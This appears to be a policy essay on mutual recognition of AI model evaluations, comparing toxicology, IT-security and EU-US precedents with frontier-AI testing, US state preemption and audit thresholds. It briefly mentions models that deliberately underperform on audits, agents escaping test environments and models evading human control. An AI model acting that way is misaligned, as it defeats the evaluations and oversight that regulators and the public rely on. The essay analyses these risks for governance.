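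These principles are a response to a scandal in the 1970s, when US officials discovered fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories. Regulators had been relying on reports whose underlying data nobody had checked. Government inspectors now visit laboratories and audit finished studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors.

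More than 40 countries take part in the OECD system, including non-members such as India, Brazil and South Africa. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry about €309 million a year. The OECD was assessing its own work, and the figure depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated. But the system has lasted for more than four decades, and it spares many animals from duplicate tests.

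Countries accept each other's data but make their own decisions. Two regulators can read the same cancer study, and one can ban the chemical while the other allows it. This makes the arrangement much easier to join, because no government has to defend another country's decision to its own voters.

AI evaluators could copy the record-keeping fairly soon by saving the exact model version, the prompts, every response and the scoring code, so that an inspector could reconstruct the evaluation later. The test guidelines would be harder to copy. Toxicologists refined their standard tests over decades, while AI evaluators may have to replace a test within a year because models have mastered it or learned the answers.

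### IT security: why recognition stops at a low level

The Common Criteria are a shared standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In 1998, agencies from the US, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise each other's certificates, and about 30 countries now belong to the agreement. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Before a new country can issue certificates that the rest will recognise, experts from existing members shadow one of its evaluations.

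The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means evaluators examined the product more deeply, not necessarily that it is more secure. At first, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they cut general recognition to EAL2. They still recognise some certificates up to EAL4, but only for product types with detailed requirements and tests that members wrote jointly.

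The limit exists because deep evaluations depend on the evaluator's skill and judgement. Two laboratories should agree on whether a firewall has its documented features, but they may disagree on whether it can be broken into, since one may know an attack the other has never seen. Governments keep some of those attacks secret, and they are reluctant to rely on a foreign agency's evaluation for their most sensitive systems.

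A smaller group of European governments has gone further and recognises the highest levels for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories had worked closely together on how to attack such devices and rate the difficulty of an attack.

Recognition of AI audits could follow the same pattern. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues also rise with the depth of the audit, and the deepest audits would depend on the auditor's judgement. A large group of countries might accept each other's AAL-1 audits and a few precisely defined evaluations, while close allies also accepted each other's deeper audits. The drawback is that the most widely accepted audits would be the least informative about catastrophic risk.

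### The EU and the US: 19 years to accept an inspection

The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with separate annexes for six sectors. US officials put the trade it covered at close to $50 billion a year. The annexes had very different fates:

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility | Both sides designated laboratories and used the annexes |
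| Electrical safety | The US workplace-safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself, and the EU suspended the annex |
| Medical devices | The annex never came into full use |
| Medicine inspections | The annex stalled for years, and a revised version took effect in 2017 |

Electromagnetic compatibility means that one device doesn't disturb another, which a laboratory can measure in physical units. Electrical safety is also quite measurable, so the failure there had more to do with institutions. Trade officials negotiated the agreement, but a safety agency had to carry it out, and that agency saw no reason to give up its own approval process.

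The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a change in the law and direct observation of European inspectors before it would rely on their inspections of drug factories under the medicines annex. A 2012 US law gave it clear authority to rely on foreign inspections it judged good enough, and from 2014 its staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The revised annex took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight EU countries. By July 2019, 21 years after the original signature, it had recognised all 28 for human medicines.

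By then the FDA also had its own reason to cooperate. Drug production had spread around the world, and each inspection the FDA skipped in Germany or Sweden freed staff to visit a riskier factory elsewhere.

### What helped and what got in the way

Mutual recognition worked best when testers could measure something precisely and keep records that others could check. It was also easier to accept when the importing regulator kept the final decision. In AI testing, two governments could therefore agree fairly easily on whether an evaluator had cut a test environment off from the internet or kept complete records. They would find it much harder to agree that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

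The electrical and medicines annexes also show that mutual recognition works only if regulators want the agreement and have enough staff to check their partners. An AI agency with too few experts to test models at home may have none to send abroad for these checks, but it also has the most to gain from relying on other regulators, as the FDA did.

Agreements between each pair of countries can also become a burden as their number grows. Ten governments would need 45, so a single arrangement with common rules, like the OECD's, would be far easier to run.

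Duplicate tests can, however, catch dangers that a single test misses. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, three evaluators working independently would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Under mutual recognition, only one evaluator tests the model, so the chance of missing the ability is 20%. Developers could also take their models to the country with the most lenient evaluators, and every other country would have to accept the results. Countries that adopt mutual recognition should therefore spend part of the savings on repeating a random sample of one another's tests.

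### No such agreement for frontier AI

No two governments appear to have agreed to accept each other's tests of frontier models. Christoph (2026) wrote in February, in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore couldn't easily reuse an evaluation report written for the EU's AI Office. His proposal deliberately stops short of mutual recognition.

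Two existing arrangements come fairly close to mutual recognition. The EU AI Act allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to certify high-risk products for the European market. This covers products such as medical software, but frontier models don't need a certificate. Companies can also get certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, as Anthropic did in January 2025, and buyers in many countries accept them. These certificates show that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not what its models can do.

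The third is joint testing. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each government's own experts took part, so neither had to rely on the other's results. Joint testing builds the familiarity that mutual recognition depends on, but it does little to reduce the developer's burden.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

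The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the new, narrower mandate focuses on measuring and evaluating advanced models. Countries would need a common way of measuring before they could recognise each other's test results.

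The network has run three joint exercises.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, whether its answers stuck to a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. The pilot was meant to show whether different institutes could run the same tests and get comparable results.

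In February 2025, an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. An AI model graded the answers, and the participants compared its grades with those of human reviewers. Its reliability also varied by language and type of harm.

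In July 2025, the institutes turned to testing agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants were more interested in how the test set-up affected the results than in ranking models.

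The language results give countries a good reason to be careful about recognizing each other's tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, so an Indian regulator that accepted an English-only test could miss the problem. An agreement could require each evaluator to test in its partners' main languages, but the evaluator would then need reviewers who speak them.

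The exercises also had limits as peer checks. The participants worked together on the tests and knew they were in an exercise, whereas good peer checks would compare work each institute had done independently. And the US is not on UK AISI's list of participants in the agent exercise, although it belongs to the network and is home to most of the leading developers.

The network has since published a best-practice document, but it doesn't oblige members to accept each other's results. Christoph suggests a modest next step, a list of the minimum contents of an evaluation report. It would include the model version, the evaluator's access, how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities, the statistics and the known limitations. Every regulator could then read a foreign report and decide whether it was good enough, and evaluators could keep using different methods.

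This seems achievable and would remove much of the paperwork. Christoph compares it with a compliance team having to prepare five different packages for five governments. But the tests cost more than the paperwork, and a regulator that dislikes what it reads would still order a new test.

### Standards bodies

Formal standards are further behind. European product law sets broad requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies. A company that follows the official European standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirements (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*). Foreign companies can use the same standards, so they could serve as a common reference well beyond Europe.

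The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the AI Act standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Publication is planned for late 2026. The standards are mainly for high-risk products such as hiring tools, so they would do little for frontier models.

Pouget and Zuhdi explain why AI standards are slow to write. A good product standard leaves little to interpretation. The EU's specification for tests that diagnose HIV, for instance, sets the number of experiments, who should carry them out and the results a test must achieve. Engineers can check traditional software part by part, but they can't do this with machine-learning systems, so they have to rely on extensive testing, which may not show how a system will behave in a new situation. When the European Commission's research service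 assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated their maturity and level of detail as middling or poor. Standards writers are also reluctant to decide how much harm to people's rights is acceptable, because they doubt they have the authority.

That assessment is from 2024, and evaluators have learned a lot since. But the question of authority remains open, and it is even harder to settle between countries.

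The US prefers to start with industry. In May 2026 NIST, its standards agency, relaunched a consortium that will write "zero drafts", which are thorough early drafts of standards, including one on AI testing. NIST will pass them to the private bodies that develop standards. A separate group will write templates for documenting models and tests. But the consortium must also promote American AI, so other governments may suspect that its drafts favour American companies. Christoph wants the European standards to cite NIST's risk framework by name and use shared technical terms, which would at least make the two systems easier to compare.

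### The EU code as a common reference

The EU's Code of Practice is the best candidate for a common reference for frontier models. It is specific about what a developer should document, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the largest Western developers therefore already have to prepare model reports in the form the code describes.

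Christoph thinks this gives the EU more influence than its prohibitions do. If one European package costs less than several national ones, developers will want other governments to accept it. Countries that mostly import AI have reason to agree, because it saves them the cost of building their own system. He concedes that countries with ambitions to build AI may prefer their own assurance system, even at a higher cost, to train local evaluators.

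A foreign regulator could use a shared report only if the report followed a common structure and the regulator could see enough of it. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and to give new evaluators a quick route to accreditation. Researchers at RAND have proposed an EU task force to write the underlying standards, with "portability" between jurisdictions as one of its four aims.

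A weakness of the code as an international standard is that the EU wrote it to support a European law. Other governments can adopt it but have no vote on its revisions. An American administration that rejects European regulation is unlikely to base its own tests on the code, even though American companies follow it.

### The same problem among American states

American developers face a similar difficulty with state laws, but Congress can displace those laws by passing one of its own, whereas countries have to negotiate.

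The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have displaced for three years state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to everyone would have stayed in force. The draft would have reached well beyond frontier safety, since Roll Call reports that it would have displaced California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

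In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state protections in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

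The narrower FRONTIER Act bill of July would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected minors, set rules for companies that use AI and decided what their own agencies buy, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

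Under Trahan's November summary, the federal rule would be a minimum rather than a maximum. States could set stricter rules, but federal law would override weaker ones. This protects the public from a weak federal law, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. Incident deadlines are easy to rank because the shorter one is stricter, but audit requirements are harder to compare. A federal law might require two assessments a year by a federally licensed evaluator, while a state law requires only one but gives its state-accredited evaluator deeper access. A court could reasonably find either law more protective, so cautious developers would comply with both.

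Industry groups say such differences are already costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. At the panel Keith covered, the association's head, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state.

His argument is stronger for AI products in general than for frontier testing. Trahan's office names frontier laws from only three states, and DLA Piper notes that only Illinois requires third-party audits. The states have also copied one another. Utah's failed bill HB 286, for example, would have used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and $500 million revenue test as California. State rules have therefore converged considerably without any federal law, though mostly in definitions and disclosure.

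California has passed standards for independent verification organizations, and New York is considering accreditation from 2029. If more states license their own evaluators and Congress adds federal licences, one company might need three evaluators to examine the same model. Mutual recognition is an alternative to a ceiling or a floor. States could keep their own requirements but accept a report from any evaluator licensed by another state or the federal government, provided the report covered what their own law requires.

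California's SB 53 already contains a small version of mutual recognition. It lets state officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. Extending this to audits would spare developers a second audit without lowering the state's standard.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That probably makes a floor more likely than a ceiling, but it does not make a law certain. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

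The outcome will also affect foreign governments. If Japan wanted American regulators to accept Japanese tests, it would have to know whose requirements those tests must satisfy. An agreement with the federal government would cover the federal rules, but if those rules were only a floor, a developer might still need a separate test for California.

### Secret tests and withheld models

Some of the most important tests are hard to share between countries. Anthropic said in 2024 that the knowledge needed to evaluate certain national-security risks is classified, so only certain governments can do it well. A government that runs such a test could tell an ally that a model passed, but perhaps not which questions it asked. The ally would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the method, which is the opposite of how recognition works for chemicals. Countries that already share intelligence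 could manage this, but others would probably be told only the result.

A testing body needs access to a model before it can share results. In 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities considered them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. The administration reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed" about permanence.

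If this can happen to a close ally with the best-funded testing body of its kind, other countries have even less assurance of access. A treaty with clear duties on access would offer more protection than goodwill, though a government can also suspend a treaty. The agreement could require the US to at least share its own test results if it withheld a model.

Countries also differ widely in their capacity to test AI models. Kenya and the UK belong to the same network, but few members could test a frontier model in depth. The Common Criteria arrangement, which has two kinds of membership, offers a workable answer. A country with no testing laboratory can accept certificates without issuing any, and it can send experts to watch evaluations until it is ready to run its own. Until then, it depends on other countries to judge what is worth testing. A small country might care more about fraud in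 its own language than about novel pathogens, so it should have a say in which tests are chosen even if it runs none.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make the subject the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency, LBC reports. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, so a common list of report contents looks more realistic in the near term than a single standard.

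### The United States and China

Distrust is greatest between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers. Neither would readily let the other's evaluators examine an unreleased model, because the access needed to find dangerous abilities would also reveal commercial and military secrets. China isn't a member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, confirms both the dialogue and the channel. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott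 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the weakest kind of coordination in the table.

The meeting in Shenzhen later that month produced promises but few procedures. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but nobody has said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Two days before the summit began, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced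 chips.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it has large gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each side could stay silent about an escaped agent and claim that the incident fell below the threshold.

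Sharing reports of incidents is a better starting point for countries than sharing test results. A country that receives an alert about an attack under way can check its own networks, so the alert is useful even if the country distrusts the sender. A report that a model passed a safety test is of little use unless the country receiving it trusts the tester.

Rules for keeping models contained during tests may be a good second subject, because inspectors can check a network connection more easily than a judgement about risk. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set such rules and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report news agency, 2026). Both countries would benefit if the other's agents stayed inside their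 test environments, and neither would have to reveal what its models can do. They would still need a way to check compliance, but inspectors at a data centre would be at least as unwelcome as evaluators.

Technical experts could prepare some of this without waiting for the governments. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, plans a bill that would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety metrics, testing protocols and verification methods. Joint work on verifying tests could be valuable, but researchers would have to avoid teaching each other how to make models more dangerous. They could begin with published methods and with open-weight models, which researchers in both countries can already download.

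## Where the four criteria conflict

A lawmaker who improves a testing regime on one criterion usually changes how it does on the others. Most of the conflicts involve trust, because the easiest way to reduce the burden on small developers, narrow the scope or satisfy many countries at once is to test less, which gives people less reason for trust.

### Trust and burden

In 2024 Anthropic asked for a balance between assurance and ease of administration, but didn't say where that balance lies. Brundage and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how the burden grows with the level of assurance. An audit at AAL-1, their lowest level, takes between a few weeks and a few months. AAL-2 takes at least months, and AAL-3 takes years. They expect higher levels to cost both the company and the auditor more.

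The table applies the earlier illustrative rate of $2,000 per expert per day to invented audit teams.

| Level | Team and time | Fee | Share of a $30 million yearly budget | Share of a $1.5 billion yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 4 experts for 30 days | $240,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| AAL-2 | 8 experts for 120 days | $1.9 million | 6.4% | 0.13% |
| AAL-3 | 15 experts for 230 days a year | $6.9 million a year | 23% | 0.46% |

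For the higher fee at AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that customers are using the audited model. But Brundage and colleagues think audits at the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. People who suspect AI companies of hiding problems therefore want the most expensive kind of assurance.

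A cheap audit can also mislead even when all its findings are true. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor establishes that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier research model or a version made for one customer. A small developer with a single model has fewer places to hide a problem, so a cheap audit may reveal more about it than about Google.

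One proposal is to use cheaper audits where an error would do little harm and deeper ones where it would do a lot. This is sensible, but it doesn't reduce the burden on a small developer whose model is dangerous.

Some changes would increase trust while adding almost no burden on developers. If a regulator chose the evaluator, or received the report at the same time as the developer, the test would take no longer. None of the main proposals has a regulator assign evaluators, so lawmakers could increase trust a good deal before they had to increase the burden.

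Better tests may also prevent heavier rules later. Anthropic predicted in 2024 that major incidents would lead to stifling, ineffective "knee-jerk" regulation. In September 2026, after a summer of such incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A pause would hurt a small lab much more than an audit would, though nobody can know whether better testing would have prevented the bill.

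### Trust and narrow scope

In one exit poll, 56% of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring report that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI and data centres, so it doesn't measure how many voters were worried about bioweapons. Some were probably thinking of their electricity bills, which testing AI models would not lower.

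The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, covers a much narrower set of risks. It defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, those deaths wouldn't qualify, and neither would a hiring model's unfair rejection of a million applicants.

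Civil-society groups object to the scope of such laws, but also to who writes the standards. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, along with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They had three main demands:

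- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

These demands are compatible with a narrow scope. The signatories focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, and listed extra protections for children who use chatbots among other measures worth attention. A group this varied may have found it easier to agree on who should write the standards than on every harm to test for. The letter is evidence of what organised groups will accept, which may differ from what the public wants.

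The proposed FRONTIER Act only partly meets the demand for government standards. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds. Fathom, which wants competing evaluators to develop the methods, defends this kind of flexibility. But it also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

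Both sides want a public standard and mandatory outside checks. They disagree about how much of the standard officials should write, which depends partly on how capable those officials are. At the panel Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who favours strong regulation, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

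Other proposals widen the list of harms. According to Broadband Breakfast, Utah's failed HB 286 would have required a child protection plan from large frontier developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and might foreseeably reach minors. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework combines federal testing for catastrophic risks with human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and would let people challenge decisions that AI had influenced.

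Cantwell's approach seems better for everyday harms. Whether a model treats loan applicants fairly depends on the bank's data and procedures, so testing the model alone would miss much of the problem. But rules about use need political support too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

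Testing the largest developers' models for more harms puts the extra cost on companies that can pay it. Extending the tests to smaller companies is harder to reconcile with limiting the burden on small developers, but it may be necessary when their models pose the same danger.

### Trust and shared standards

When countries have to agree on one standard, the least demanding country can keep the others from setting a stricter one. Suppose five governments want evaluations lasting 20, 40, 60, 80 and 200 expert-days. The table compares three arrangements for a developer that sells its model in all five countries.

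| Arrangement | Expert-days in total | Who gets less testing than their government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate evaluations | 400 | Nobody |
| One common limit of 20 days | 20 | People in four countries |
| A common minimum of 20 days, with each country accepting longer evaluations done elsewhere | 200 | Nobody |

The common minimum halves the work without reducing anyone's protection, but only if the longest evaluation includes everything in the shorter ones. If one country cares about safeguards in Telugu and another about attacks on hospitals, the work falls by less than half.

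Americans disagree about the same choice in state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the federal draft of June 2026 would turn a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call (2026). Conservatives also objected, and Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

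Butler would have Congress match the strongest protections in any state. This would protect people in the strictest state and give developers a single standard, but they would then bear the costs of complying with the strictest state's rules everywhere. The coalition's floor would let each state decide whether to be stricter, but rules would vary more between states.

A government needs more trust to accept a foreign tester's results than to adopt a foreign standard. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-4 audit, their highest level, would give "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. No one can yet carry out such an audit, so a government that accepts another country's results has to rely heavily on that country's honesty and competence.

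A competent tester needs more than legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A government planning to rely on European tests would need to know how many experts the Commission has and how much access they get to models.

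Shared standards can also increase trust, because a developer can't avoid a strict test by moving to another country with the same rule. One country's rules may also protect people elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposed in September, including outside evaluators, had already become law in Europe in August 2025. If developers use the same safeguards worldwide, Americans benefit from European rules they had no vote on.

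### The easier pairs

Narrow scope mostly helps to keep the burden low, because companies outside the rule don't have to comply. But a company that grows past the threshold takes on new duties all at once. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, EU amendments in 2026 extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Companies can therefore grow larger before they face this increase in duties, when they can better afford it, but the amendments don't remove it.

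Shared standards lower the burden by preventing duplicate tests, but writing the standards takes time that large companies can spare more easily. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and spends half the year on standards meetings, that time costs 0.75% of revenue at a company with $20 million in sales and close to 0% at one with $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act bill would require large developers' safety frameworks to address how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, so whoever shapes those practices in standards meetings would also influence what regulators expect.

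Narrow scope makes coordination harder when countries' rules cover different models. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the same model falls below the American thresholds. European regulators may therefore have an evaluation to share when American regulators have none. A shared compute threshold looks like an easy remedy.

### Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

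Suppose Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and kept the revenue and spending tests. Congress would have to make this change because the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. The table shows the effect on some invented cases, including the open-weight developer and the university from earlier.

| Case | Threshold of 10²⁶ | Threshold of 10²⁵ |
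|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; $240 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years | Not covered | Large tier, with an annual audit |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP; $30 million in revenue and $90 million in AI spending over three years | Not covered | Lowest tier, with public reports and incident reporting |
| A smaller model from a very large developer: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer may leave it out of its safety framework | Framework must cover it |
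| University: 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |

The number of additions is uncertain. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. Many of these may come from companies that the bill already covers, in which case the number of new models would overstate the number of new companies.

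**Cost.** A $2 million audit would cost the open-weight developer 2.5% of its yearly revenue, or 0.5% of its AI spending. The start-up wouldn't need an audit, but its reports would take 2% of its revenue if they cost an illustrative $200,000 a year. Small companies worry more about fines. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the maximum civil penalty for breaking the bill's reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day, so ten days of one violation could cost the start-up a year's revenue. Violating an emergency order could cost it that much in one day.

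The government would learn about serious incidents involving the added models and could issue emergency orders against those models. However, a developer could wait until the day of release to publish its report on a new model. If it also published the model's weights that day, a warning in the report would come too late to stop people from downloading them.

The lower threshold would still miss specialised biology tools and many small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. A separate threshold can help with a single risk. As Cohere notes, the White House's 2023 executive order on AI set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. The order could therefore cover biology models trained with a thousandth of the computation without covering every chatbot trained with that amount.

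The change wouldn't cover everyday harms either, because the definition of catastrophic risk would stay the same. Congress would also have to lower the threshold again as algorithms improved.

**Match with the EU.** The American and EU thresholds would be equal, but the duties would still differ. In the EU, the start-up would have to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed none. The American bill would mostly require it to report. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't exempt the start-up from the EU duties, because the open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

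The EU's threshold may also change. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio support revising it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ while the US lowered its own to 10²⁵, the two would only swap thresholds. Regulators who want matching coverage need to agree on future changes as well as the current thresholds.

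**Trust.** More companies would face some scrutiny, but each might get less of it. If evaluators can supply 9,600 expert-days a year, they can do ten of the AAL-2 audits in the first table. With 30 developers to audit instead of ten, they could spend an average of only 320 days on each, a third of what an AAL-2 audit takes. Regulators have limited time too. Arab 48 reports that in October the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers to questions about safety and security.

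The lower threshold therefore widens coverage but makes scrutiny less thorough. This seems worthwhile for incident reports, which need few experts, but much less so for audits unless the supply of evaluators grows.

### Tiered duties

Tiers reduce this trade-off by giving developers audits of different depth. In the example, the original ten developers could keep their AAL-2 audits while the 20 new ones had AAL-1 audits of 120 expert-days each:

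(10 × 960) + (20 × 120) = 12,000 expert-days

Tiered audits would take 12,000 days, 25% more than evaluators can supply, but AAL-2 audits for all 30 companies would take 28,800 days, three times the supply. Tiers also limit what the smallest companies pay.

Most tiers sort companies by money, which doesn't always match how dangerous their models are. A start-up with an unusually capable biology model could stay in the lowest tier while a much larger company with a harmless model paid for deep audits. A regulator could move the start-up to a higher tier when evidence showed that its model was dangerous, but the start-up would then suddenly face costs it hadn't planned for. In the newsletter, amuse asks whether a new lab can read its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. A lab that could change tier after one test result would struggle to budget.

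Tiers can also confuse the public. Two developers could both advertise an "independent audit" when one had six weeks of outside tests and the other gave its auditor months of access to records and staff. Few customers would know the difference, so the audit report and any label should state the level of the audit and what the auditor couldn't check.

Tiers also make coordination harder, because each country has to decide which foreign tier matches its own. The EU puts every model with systemic risk under the same basic duties, while the proposed FRONTIER Act has three tiers. An American report on a company in the lowest tier might contain too little information for a European regulator, so the company would need another evaluation.

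### Publicly funded testing

Public funding removes the fee and the evaluator's incentive to please a paying client. At $2,000 a day, the 12,000 expert-days in the tiered example would cost $24 million a year, not counting computing power and secure facilities. This exceeds the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Congress could easily afford it.

Finding the experts would be harder. The programme would need about 55 of them if each worked 220 days a year, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A shortage would make developers wait for tests, which would be expensive for a start-up that can't release its product in the meantime, even if the test is free.

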